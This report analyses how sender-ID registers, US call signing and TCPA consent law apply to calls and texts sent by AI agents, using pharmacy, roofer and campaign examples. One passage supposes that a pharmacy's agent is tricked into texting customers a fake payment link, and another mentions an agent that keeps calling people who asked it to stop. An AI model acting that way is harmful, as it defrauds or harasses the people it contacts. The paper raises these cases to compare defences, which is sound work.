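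The fall in total cases since 2024 is even harder to credit to the register, which had been compulsory for almost two years when the fall began. The police attribute part of the fall to the codes of practice for online platforms that Singapore introduced in 2024. The improvement continued in the first half of 2026, when losses fell to S$410.6 million from S$500.2 million a year earlier. But the *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) also describes fake courier messages sent through Apple's iMessage, from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters. A few years earlier, scammers might have sent the same messages as ordinary texts under a courier's name.

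The Irish evidence covers a shorter period, but it also suggests that a register can protect names without stopping fraud by text. One large bank told ComReg that it had received no reports of texts imitating its sender name since the register began. Another bank, AIB, found that texts accounted for nearly 60 percent of reported frauds in the first ten months of 2025. Six of those months came before labelling started, so the figure cannot show whether the register reduced fraud. Casey reports that scams soon moved to ordinary Irish mobile numbers, but she relies on messages that acquaintances showed her, and her employer sells products to filter such texts.

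ComReg also publishes the share of texts sent under a name that get the scam label, which fell from 3 or 4 percent in August 2025 to under 2.5 percent by May 2026. The share is a poor measure of fraud because it also falls whenever an honest business registers. Australia's register has been compulsory only since July 2026, so there is not yet a full year of results.

### What an AI agent could write under each system

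A register of names does not restrict wording, so a pharmacy's AI agent can write a different text to every customer, and the regulator can still trace each text to the pharmacy, as carriers can under 10DLC. An Indian operator would reject most of those texts because their wording could not have been approved in advance. The pharmacy could still let an agent decide whom to text, when, and with which approved template, but the agent would have almost no control over the wording.

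India's restriction protects recipients if an agent sends something it shouldn't. If someone tricked the pharmacy's agent into texting customers a link to a fake payment page, the Indian operator would block the text because the link is not on the approved list. Under a register of names, the same text could arrive under the pharmacy's real name and without a warning, which would make it more convincing than an ordinary scam.

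Ofcom's new rules offer some of this protection without templates. Mobile operators, and the aggregators that contract with them directly, will have to block texts that contain links or phone numbers known from scam reports. Their systems will look for exact matches and need not interpret the wording, so an agent can word its texts freely. The systems will miss a new scam link until somebody reports it.

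Template checking adds little to identification. In India, the registration of a business and its header already identifies the business behind a text, and the template only controls what that business can say. A country that wants to know who is responsible for an agent's texts could therefore adopt India's identity check without the templates.

A register of names suits agents that send notices better than agents that hold conversations. ComReg describes texts sent under a name as a one-way channel, used for things like appointment reminders and security codes. An agent that answers customers' questions needs a number they can reply to, and the Singaporean, Australian and Irish registers do not cover ordinary numbers. The pharmacy's reminder would come from a registered name, but the conversation that followed would probably take place on a number outside the register.

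Like the sailing club, a business that buys an agent from a software company may not know which aggregator carries the agent's texts. Australia's rules deal with this better than Ireland's. ACMA's *International message providers SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025) lists software services and automated marketing platforms among the companies that may count as message providers. Such providers must offer to register their customers' names and check each customer's right to use them, according to ACMA's *Australian message providers SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025). A company that sells texting agents in Australia would probably have the same duties, and it would know which aggregator it uses.

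## Signing calls, checking customers and tracing calls back

Registers of text senders do not cover phone calls. For calls, the United States relies mainly on a digital signature that the caller's phone company attaches to the number. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress ordered phone companies to adopt this system, called STIR/SHAKEN, and the largest had to start by 30 June 2021. Phone companies must also know who their customers are and help trace suspect calls.

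### How a phone company signs a call

A provider needs permission to sign calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions, and a contractor issues a credential to each provider that meets them. The provider uses this credential to get a digital certificate from one of 11 certification authorities. Certificates expire, so a provider that loses its credential will eventually be unable to sign calls.

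Suppose a pharmacy chain phones a customer about a prescription. The pharmacy's phone company, the originating provider, grades how well it knows the pharmacy and the pharmacy's right to the displayed number as A, B or C. It puts the number, the grade and its name into a block of data, signs the block with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. Any intermediate providers pass the block along. The customer's phone company, the terminating provider, uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the signed number is the one on display.

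| Grade | What the originating provider asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The pharmacy calls from a number that this phone company assigned to it |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The pharmacy displays a number that it got from another phone company |
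| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | The call arrives from a phone company abroad |

The difference between an A and a B depends on what counts as a verified link. The technical standard leaves this "up to service provider policy" and warns only that a lax provider may damage its own reputation.

### What the signature leaves out

A valid signature shows which provider signed the call and that nobody has changed the number since. It does not include the pharmacy's name. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) says signing can help people spot a faked number but "does not let them know who is calling".

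The signature covers only routing data, so it also cannot show the purpose of a call, whether the call is a scam or whether an AI system will speak when somebody answers, according to the Congressional Research Service. A fraudster who rents a number through a shell company can get an A, because the shell company has a right to the number. An AI agent calling from the pharmacy's own number can and should get an A too, because the phone company's customer and the number are the same whether a pharmacist or a machine speaks.

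### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells signing software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) that 44.9 percent of US calls reached the recipient's phone company with a signature, and only 29.7 percent arrived with an A-level attestation.

The Congressional Research Service gives a higher figure, reporting that about 45 percent of call traffic is "fully signed", its term for an A. This is so close to TransNexus' total for all three grades that the Service has probably mistaken that total for the share of calls graded A. The FCC's triennial report to Congress is not much help in settling this because, according to the Service, the FCC judges whether the technology works when providers use it as designed separately from how many of them do.

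Most missing signatures are lost in transit. The signature travels in the set-up message of an internet-based call, and older telephone equipment has no place for it, so the signature is lost if the call crosses even one old link between two modern networks. Calls between large carriers seldom have this problem. TNS (2026), a call analytics company, found that 85 percent of traffic between seven of the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller carriers.

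Some signatures may be lost deliberately. The FCC is concerned that some providers route calls over older networks to remove them. In 2025 it proposed that companies with these networks either replace them or adopt another method of authenticating calls. The phone industry has written three standards for such methods, and the FCC considers two of them ready, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*.

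Texts have no signatures at all, although the industry is working on them.

It is hard to say how much signing has reduced robocalls. The Congressional Research Service mentions that spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11 percent from 2021 to 2022, a decline credited to signing, but it cautions that call volumes vary over time.

### Wrong grades

A signature is only as reliable as the provider's judgement, and providers earn money from the calls they grade. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A, a higher share than TransNexus found among calls in general. The two samples differ too much to compare closely, but an A clearly doesn't show that a caller is honest.

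Other evidence supports this. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which should never get an A because no customer can have the right to use such numbers. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57 percent.

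Some of these errors are honest mistakes. An originating provider may serve the caller through a chain of resellers and never learn who the caller is. In other cases, the caller got its number from a different phone company, and the provider has no record of the assignment. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and believes fraudsters exploit it.

ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, analysed a sample of problem calls and found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of them. Excluding a few dozen carriers could therefore greatly reduce fraudulent traffic.

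The Governance Authority can exclude them but rarely has. It told FCC staff that the only credentials it had permanently revoked on its own initiative belonged to providers that had failed to pay their fees or supply revenue data. It has revoked others after FCC enforcement. Some providers that drew complaints about wrong grades corrected the problem and kept or regained their credentials. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

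### Removing providers from the network

The FCC can cut a provider off from the US phone network by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, because phone companies may accept calls only from providers listed there.

The FCC used this power widely in 2025, after warning 2,411 providers in December 2024 that their filings were deficient. In early August 2025 it removed 185 providers, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a suspect call, its entry point from abroad, or a company that did not respond. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. The removals may have contributed to the recent dip in YouMail's robocall count, but the count includes lawful calls and cannot show the cause.

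Getting into the database is much easier for providers than complying with FCC rules. Providers certify their own compliance, and the FCC acknowledges in *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) that bad actors get in, or get back in after removal.

In July 2026, 6,689 of more than 11,000 filings listed the provider as having fully or partly adopted call signing, but only 2,143 providers had permission to sign. The FCC asked whether companies were sharing credentials. A provider may hire a contractor to sign its calls, but since 18 September 2025 a rule (Federal Register, 2025) has required it to choose the grade itself and use its own certificate. At least some of the 6,689 claims are therefore likely to be wrong.

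### Tracing a call

The Industry Traceback Group opens a case after complaints, reports from phone companies or police, or calling patterns that suggest fraud; it does not monitor all traffic. Each provider in the chain then has 24 hours to respond through an online portal, so a call that passed through five companies can take most of a week to trace. A surviving signature helps because it identifies the provider that signed the call.

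Once the group finds the originating provider, that company must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account. A trace can also end early if a provider does not answer. In November 2026 the FCC blocked eight providers that had ignored several requests, and gave all other companies two days from 13 November to stop accepting their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

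A successful trace does not always stop the calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a provider that many tracebacks had identified as a source of scam calls. The companies that carried its traffic were repeatedly made aware of this but kept carrying it.

Many traces lead abroad, where US agencies have little power. About 90 percent of all robocalls appear to start in the United States, but research cited by the Congressional Research Service suggests that a large share of the illegal ones, and perhaps most, come from other countries. The FCC has created a public threat list of persistent offenders to warn foreign regulators and phone companies. The first entry, in May 2024, was a group of companies and people known as Royal Tiger.

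### The New Hampshire calls

In January 2024, Lingo Telecom wrongly gave an A to all 3,978 of the fake Biden calls it put on the network. The calls displayed Kathy Sullivan's mobile number, and Lingo had not checked whether its customer, Life Corp., had any right to use it. Lingo relied on Life's general assurance that it would use only numbers with which it had a verified association.

On those facts, the calls should have received a B, because Lingo had put them on the network and knew Life but had not verified Life's link to the number. Phone companies are more likely to label or block calls rated B, so the recipients' companies might have been more suspicious, but the rating would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the calls.

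Phone companies must also block calls that display certain numbers, such as unassigned numbers and a bank's incoming-only helpline. This rule would not have helped either, because Sullivan's mobile was an ordinary working number.

The traceback and subpoenas led to Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, and the FCC fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the law against spoofing. The charge concerned the spoofed number, not the cloned voice, which the FCC ruled on only after the calls. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have had no spoofing case, even though voters would have heard the same message in the same voice.

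New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had admitted ordering the calls, so the case did not fail because the caller couldn't be identified. His lawyers disputed whether the state's laws covered what he had done.

Under the compliance plan in its $1 million settlement, Lingo must check its customers' information more thoroughly and collect a tax or business registration number for every business account. Even with these checks, Lingo would have had no record of Kramer.

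### Collecting the fines

People who make illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines. The FCC cannot sue to collect a fine, so it must refer the case to the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the offender or has more urgent cases. The department actively pursued two of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

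The record for 2024 was slightly better. The department won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed calls. It also obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that facilitated billions of illegal robocalls, but suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

Fines work better against providers that want to stay in business, like Lingo. Removal from the database is probably a more serious threat to a company set up to carry fraudulent traffic, because it takes effect within days and does not depend on finding money to collect.

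### What the FCC has adopted and what it has proposed

The FCC has announced many changes since 2025, but the most ambitious are proposals:

| Measure | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Providers must choose the grade and sign with their own certificate | Final, in effect since 18 September 2025 |
| Internet phone companies that get numbers directly must certify that they will not assist robocallers | Final, in effect since 19 March 2026, with a separate deadline for the certifications |
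| Three Chinese carriers lose direct access to US numbers | Adopted by vote on 19 November 2026 |
| Phones show a verified caller name | Proposed in October 2025 |
| Companies that get numbers through resellers must also certify | Proposed on 26 March 2026 |
| Phone companies must make specific identity checks on customers (FCC 26-27) | Proposed on 30 April 2026 |
| Phone companies must investigate the providers that send them calls, and follow stricter grading rules (FCC 26-32) | Proposed on 20 May 2026 |
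| Stricter entry to the Robocall Mitigation Database (FCC 26-49) | Proposed on 22 July 2026 |

**Access to numbers.** The FCC (2025) adopted the certification rule because robocallers were avoiding call signing by using internet phone companies with direct access to numbers. New applicants already had to make these certifications, and the order extended the requirement to companies that had received access before August 2024. Roth Jackson's *FCC Adopts Certification Obligations for I-VoIP Providers Who Directly Obtained NANP Numbers* (2026) gives the effective date. But numbers can pass through several resellers before they reach a caller, and the order does not cover those resellers. The FCC (2026) therefore proposed in March to extend the requirement to every provider that receives numbers, directly or indirectly.

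The November vote concerned China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes it as a measure against both robocalls and espionage. The measure excludes these three companies but does not help to identify callers who get their numbers elsewhere.

**Verified names.** The October 2025 proposal would require a phone company that shows its customer a call's A grade to show the caller's verified name too. Displaying the name, a practice known as call branding, would tell recipients who is calling, which the signature does not. But the name would come from the same originating provider that chose the grade. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, warned that a bad provider might "turn a blind eye to fake information", and TNS told the FCC to fix the A grade first. Their objection is sound, because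 a displayed name could make calls from a careless or corrupt provider more convincing.

**Customer checks.** Phone companies must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but the rule does not specify what to check. The FCC (2026) asked whether phone companies should collect at least a name, a physical address, a government identification number and a second phone number before giving service. A high-volume customer would also state the purpose of its calls and the internet address it will call from. The phone company would verify this information against documents such as incorporation records, and keep it all for four years after the customer leaves.

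The FCC also listed signs that should prompt a closer look, such as a virtual office, a newly created website or payment in cryptocurrency. An honest young AI company could easily have the first two.

Under the FCC's proposal, a provider that failed in its duty would face a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call. For Lingo's 3,978 calls, that would come to $9.9 million, almost ten times what the company agreed to pay. The FCC prefers this to a fine per customer, which would not increase with the number of illegal calls the customer made.

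**Checks on other providers.** FCC 26-32 would make each phone company investigate the providers that send it calls. The company would have to collect their owners' names and identity documents, their bank details and any record of investigations in the past five years, and refuse or drop any provider likely to be a source of illegal calls. The FCC thinks it can demand more here than in customer checks because there are far fewer providers than customers. The database held 10,872 providers in April 2026, whereas the country has about 471 million phone connections.

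The same proposal would write the three grades into federal rules and forbid the shortcut that Lingo took, so a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer justify an A. To give an A, the provider would need to have assigned the number itself or seen other acceptable proof. That proof might be a delegate certificate, a digital credential from the company that assigned the number, which the caller can show to whichever company carries its calls.

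The FCC suggested that the customer checks take effect six months after the White House budget office approves the paperwork, and that the checks on other providers take effect at least twelve months after publication of a final rule.

### When the customer runs agents for thousands of clients

A phone company's checks on its customers work best when the customer is also the caller. Suppose a company rents AI voice agents to 3,000 small businesses, including dentists, roofers and a few political consultants. It buys phone service in bulk, so the phone company's customer is that company, not the small businesses using its agents.

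The phone company could carry out every check in FCC 26-27 and still learn nothing about the platform's clients. It would have the platform's legal name, street address and registration number. The stated purpose might be "customer calls for small businesses", which is accurate but covers almost anything. The roofer and the dentist would share the internet address of the platform's servers. If the roofer's agent kept calling people who had asked it to stop, a traceback would end at the platform, as the New Hampshire trace first ended at Life.

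The FCC has noticed this problem with older calling software, and asked whether phone companies should collect more information about customers that use dialling platforms with weak identity checks. In FCC 26-49, it took the view that dialling platforms and cloud services are themselves voice providers if they supply calls to end users with US phone numbers. On that view, an agent platform would have to file in the database and answer traceback requests within 24 hours. Under FCC 26-32, it would also have to grade each client's calls, and could not properly give an A to a client it had never identified.

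The FCC proposes to define the end user as "the ultimate consumer of voice service". A roofer who rents a phone line and talks to customers on it clearly fits. But a roofer who tells an agent to find ten jobs this week doesn't use a phone, and may not know that the agent is making calls. The platform could argue that it uses the phone service itself and sells the roofer sales leads. If regulators accepted this, the platform would be an ordinary customer with no duty under these rules to identify anyone.

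This ambiguity is older than AI agents. In 2023 Numeracle asked about a company whose office software lets medical practices schedule automated reminder calls. Numeracle thought the company probably did not see itself as a phone company and that the legal answer was unclear. The FCC quoted the example in 2026 and has asked for comments on how to classify such companies. To find who is responsible for a call, it would make more sense to treat the client as the end user, because the platform is the only company in the chain that deals with the client directly.

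A platform could also make its clients traceable by giving each one a separate number, so that a complaint about a number leads to one client. Delegate certificates could strengthen the link between number and client, since the industry standard allows businesses as well as phone companies to hold them. If the platform instead draws numbers from a shared pool, a dentist and a roofer may use the same number on the same day, and a call can be traced to one of them only through the platform's own logs.

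The $2,500 penalty per call would give phone companies a strong reason to care about this. If one client's agent made 10,000 illegal calls, a phone company that had failed to check its customer properly could face a base fine of $25 million. Phone companies might respond by requiring platforms to identify their clients, or by refusing to serve small platforms.

Even with a complete list of clients, an investigator who traced a call to the roofer would not know whether he had asked for it or the agent had chosen to make it. The answer might be in the roofer's instructions and the agent's logs, but the four-year retention period in FCC 26-27 covers only identity information and its supporting documents.

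## Which automated calls and texts US law restricts, and what they must say

Even when the caller is known, whether a call was illegal in the United States depends mainly on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. The act requires consent for certain automated calls and requires callers who use a recorded or artificial voice to state who is responsible for the call. Congress passed it when telemarketers used machines that dialled numbers at random and played a recording. Today it restricts AI agents that make voice calls far more than those that send written messages.

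### Two separate triggers

The Act forbids calling a mobile phone with "any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has given prior express consent or there is an emergency (*Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, the US government's copy on govinfo). The ban also applies to callers abroad if the recipient is in the United States.

The Act restricts calls that use either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. A recorded message needs consent even if a volunteer dials each number by hand, and an autodialed call needs consent even if a person does all the talking. Summaries of the law often merge the two conditions. The Congressional Research Service, for example, defines robocalls as calls made with an autodialer that play a prerecorded or artificial voice. By that definition, an AI voice agent that phones people from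 a list would not be making robocalls, although the Act restricts its calls. In a January 2026 order, the FCC instead counted as robocalls any call or text from an autodialer and any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice.

A text message has no voice, so normally only the autodialer condition can apply to it. Calls to home landlines need consent only if they use an artificial or prerecorded voice.

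### Why a contact list is not an autodialer

Under the Act, a machine is an autodialer if it can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Courts disagreed for years about whether the quoted phrase applied to storing numbers as well as producing them. If it applied only to producing them, any software that stored a contact list and dialled it automatically was an autodialer.

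The Supreme Court settled what counts as an autodialer in Facebook v. Duguid (2021). Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, had received texts warning of an attempt to log in to an account linked to his number. Facebook's system sent these warnings automatically to numbers it had stored. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that a device is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Duguid's reading would cover practically every modern mobile phone, since phones store numbers and can reply to texts automatically.

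Most business texting software therefore falls outside the definition. A pharmacy texts its own patients and a political campaign texts people in a voter file, so neither needs software to generate phone numbers. Some plaintiffs argued that the definition still covers software that uses a random number generator to decide the order in which it dials a list, citing a footnote in the ruling that mentioned such a machine. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in Borden v. eFinancial (2022), holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves.

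The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that works from a customer list or voter file, however many people it contacts. Even if the agent chooses whom to contact, it isn't generating their phone numbers. An agent that made up numbers and tried each one would be using an autodialer.

A plaintiff might still argue that any agent able to write code meets the definition because it has the "capacity" to generate numbers. Courts would probably reject this argument. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out an FCC interpretation that counted what a device could do with added software, because it would have covered every smartphone.

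Another dispute concerns texting systems in which a person clicks to send each message. Campaigns adopted these partly to show that no machine was doing the dialling. Joe Shields asked the FCC in May 2026 to rule that such a system is an autodialer if the person's only job is to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). After Duguid, the clicking hardly affects whether a system is an autodialer if the numbers come from a list, though Shields has a point that it is often a formality. Replacing the person with an AI agent would not change the status of such a system either.

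States can go further than the Act. Florida's telemarketing law, for example, covers automated systems that select and dial numbers, even if they don't generate the numbers. An AI sales agent that picks its own prospects could meet that definition.

### AI voices are artificial voices

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act. The ruling confirmed that calls with these voices need the same consent as calls with other artificial voices, though *It seems like something from the far-off future* (Swenson, 2024) reported that the agency had outlawed such robocalls. The ruling took effect immediately because it clarified existing rules rather than making new ones, as the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains.

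Under the ruling, an AI agent that composes each sentence during a call uses an artificial voice, even though it is not playing a recording, so it needs consent to call a mobile phone. An AI system that only answers incoming calls does not need consent, because the Act restricts making calls.

Cooley doubted that the ruling would stop faked voices in political campaigns, since the TCPA has exemptions for noncommercial calls. This objection is fair for landlines, because the FCC lets a caller make up to three noncommercial calls with an artificial voice to a home landline in any 30 days without consent, if the caller honours requests to stop. Mobile phones have no such general exemption, so a political campaign needs each recipient's consent to call their mobile with an AI voice.

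### How much consent a message needs

The FCC's detailed rules, set out in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, require stronger consent for sales calls than for others. For messages to mobile phones, the federal position is roughly this:

| Message to a mobile phone | Consent needed under the TCPA |
|---|---|
| AI-voiced sales call | Signed, in writing |
| AI-voiced sales call for a tax-exempt nonprofit | Express, but not necessarily written |
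| AI-voiced information call | Express, unless an exemption applies |
| AI-voiced political call | Express |
| AI-written sales text to people on a list | None, unless the recipient is on the do-not-call registry |
| AI-written information or political text to people on a list | None |

A customer can sign a written consent agreement electronically. The agreement must authorise the seller to use an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice for marketing, and state the phone number the seller may call. The seller cannot make signing a condition of buying anything. A customer generally gives ordinary express consent by providing a number for the purpose in question.

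The exemptions for mobile phones cover narrow categories of messages, such as parcel delivery notices, bank fraud alerts and some healthcare messages. For example, a pharmacy probably doesn't need consent to have an AI voice tell patients that their prescriptions are ready if it calls only numbers that patients have provided, names itself at the start, makes no sales pitch and calls each patient at most once a day and three times a week. The calls also must not cost patients anything or use up their plan minutes.

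An agent could lose the exemption if its calls run too long. Under the rules, a healthcare call should last a minute or less, whereas a bank's fraud alert may run longer if the customer has questions. If a patient asked the pharmacy's agent about side effects and the conversation lasted five minutes, the pharmacy would be safer if it had the patient's consent.

US law also limits sales texts sent without an autodialer. A company may not send sales texts to people on the national do-not-call registry unless an exception applies, such as when the recipient has bought something from it in the past 18 months. It also may not send them before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time. Political messages are not sales solicitations, so the registry does not stop a campaign's agent from texting voters. Carriers apply stricter consent rules to commercial texts.

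A roofer might tell an AI agent to find ten jobs this week. If the agent texts 200 local homeowners, it must avoid those on the Do Not Call registry, but the TCPA doesn't require consent from the others. If it instead calls all 200 on their mobiles with the same offer in an AI voice, the roofer needs written consent from each of them.

### What a recorded or AI voice must say

Every artificial or prerecorded voice message must begin by identifying the business, person or other entity "responsible for initiating the call". A business must give the name under which it is registered with the state. The call must also include, during or after the message, a telephone number for that entity other than the number of the machine that placed the call.

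Sales calls, and landline calls that rely on an exemption from consent, must also offer an automated opt-out within two seconds of naming the caller. The opt-out must add the recipient's number to the caller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately.

This duty to identify the caller applies whether or not the person called has consented, so it also protects patients who have agreed to calls. Steve Kramer's recording did not include his name, and the only telephone number in it was Kathy Sullivan's.

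A conversational agent would break the rule if it opened with "Hi, is this Maria?" and named the company only after some small talk, because it would have identified the caller too late. The required statement also does not reveal that the voice is artificial. The FCC took up this issue in a 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls, which Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* mentions.

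No equivalent rule covers texts in general. The FCC's telemarketing rules, which also apply to telemarketing texts sent to mobile phones, require the name of the individual caller, the name of the company the call is made for, and a telephone number or address. These rules are written for callers who are named individuals and do not specify what an AI agent should give instead. The TCPA does not require political texts to name anyone, although election law may require them to name whoever paid for them.

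### Lawsuits and fines

A person who receives a call made without the required consent can sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, so the usual range is $500 to $1,500 per call. The roofer could owe $100,000 to $300,000 if his agent made 200 AI-voiced calls without consent, and a campaign could owe $10 million to $30 million if its agent made 20,000. States can sue for the same amounts on behalf of their residents.

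The requirement to identify the caller is harder for recipients to enforce because it comes from a different part of the Act, which contains no right to sue of its own. So someone who gets an anonymous AI call would normally sue over the missing consent and leave the FCC or a state to enforce the identification requirement.

The FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative hoaxers, for 1,141 political robocalls to mobile phones without consent. In 2020 the men had robocalls sent to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. They faced criminal charges as well as the fine, which was about $5.1 million, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

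The recording named both men as founders of the group behind it, so nobody had to trace the calls to learn whose they were. To punish them under the TCPA, the FCC only had to show that they had used a recorded voice without permission, not that the message was false.

The Truth in Caller ID Act, under which the FCC fined Kramer, forbids misleading caller ID in calls and texts if the sender intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The statute allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, with a $1 million limit for a continuing violation, and states can enforce it too. It does not require anyone to display a number, and expressly protects callers who withhold theirs. It excludes messages between users of the same internet messaging service, such as iMessage.

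### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

Much of what people call TCPA law is the FCC's interpretation of the Act. The Supreme Court made those interpretations less secure in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025), a case about unwanted faxes. The FCC had decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court thought it had to agree. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial courts in lawsuits under the Act must interpret it for themselves. They must respect the FCC's view but don't have to adopt it.

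Trial courts soon disagreed about texts, which the FCC has long treated as calls. Under the do-not-call provisions, a person can sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" from the same company within 12 months. In July 2025 a federal court in Illinois held in Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services that a text is not a telephone call. The same month, a federal court in Oregon reached the opposite conclusion in Wilson v. Skopos Financial.

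The Act gives some support to both sides. It defines a telephone solicitation as "a telephone call or message", so Congress seems to have seen messages as different from calls. But in 2019 Congress added a provision about "a text message sent in violation of subsection (b)", which requires consent for autodialed calls. That makes sense only if the rule on calls also covers texts. The provision supports applying the autodialer rule to texts more than it supports do-not-call lawsuits over texts, which fall under subsection (c).

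This matters for AI-written sales texts because the autodialer rule seldom applies to them, which leaves the do-not-call rules as the main federal restriction. If the Illinois court is right, people on the registry cannot sue when the roofer's agent keeps texting them, and only regulators can act.

Courts can also reconsider the FCC's ruling on AI voices, but they are unlikely to reject it, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. They are more likely to reject the rule that consent to sales calls must be written and signed, because the FCC added that rule and the Act mentions only "prior express consent".

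Another FCC consent rule, adopted in December 2023, would have limited a consumer's written consent to one seller at a time. It was aimed at comparison websites, where one click may authorise calls from dozens of companies. A federal appeals court in Atlanta struck the rule down in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect, because the FCC had added conditions that went beyond the ordinary meaning of consent. The FCC repealed it later that year. Someone who asks a comparison site for insurance quotes may therefore still agree to AI-voiced calls from many firms, and may not recognise the company that calls.

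### Opting out since November 2026

Until 25 November 2026, people could withdraw their consent by any reasonable method. On that date the FCC changed the rule, and a caller may now choose one method and ignore requests made any other way, if it clearly tells recipients which method to use. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) lists the methods a caller may choose: an automated voice or keypress system during a call, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or telephone number.

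Callers may also treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category. If a bank customer opts out of payment reminders, the bank can keep sending fraud alerts. An opt-out from a marketing message still ends all marketing from that caller.

The narrower opt-out replaced a "revoke all" rule that the FCC adopted in 2024 and repeatedly postponed. Under that rule, someone who stopped payment reminders would also have lost fraud alerts and appointment reminders. No commenter opposed changing the rule, according to the FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center supported the change provided that people could also use an automated method to stop all calls and texts from a caller. The FCC is still considering whether to require that option.

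The new rule is a step backwards for AI agents in one respect. A company that has designated a website for opt-outs may let its agent keep making informational calls to someone who has told it "please don't ring me about this again", even though a language model can understand that request. If the request comes during a sales call, the company must still record it on its own do-not-call list. Most informational texts sent to a list of numbers need no TCPA consent, so these federal rules don't cover them and the carriers' opt-out rules matter more.

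### The petition to allow AI-voiced political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let anyone use an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, to make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. It wanted to reach voters before the midterm elections on 3 November.

The group proposed the conditions that already apply to landlines, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Each caller could make up to three calls to a number in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. The calls could not cost the recipient anything. The three-call limit applies to each caller separately, so 20 groups calling about a close race could lawfully make 60 calls to one voter in 30 days.

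Club for Growth argues that AI callers would help political groups speak to voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a delivery update. The present rules look odd from this point of view. Parcel companies can make automated calls to mobile phones without consent, while candidates can make recorded calls without consent only to landlines, which excludes voters who have only a mobile phone.

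The comparison with parcels is limited because the existing exemptions cover messages about a parcel, an account or a patient, sent to someone who has a practical reason to want them. They also restrict the calls to specific subjects and generally to about a minute. Club for Growth's exemption would let a group call people who have never heard of it, on any political subject.

The Dispute Index also reports the group's claim that its calls are not robocalls. That may reasonably describe an AI agent that listens and replies, but the FCC notice shows the petition also covers prerecorded voices. If the FCC granted the petition as written, campaigns could send ordinary recordings to mobile phones under the same exemption.

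The National Consumer Law Center opposes the petition. Writing on its behalf in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warns of more unwanted calls and fake versions of recognisable voices. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". EPIC, a privacy group, told the FCC that an unwanted call to a mobile phone is at least as disruptive when it is political. It also objected that there was no workable definition. This is a practical problem because the Act requires any such exemption to specify who may call, whom and how often.

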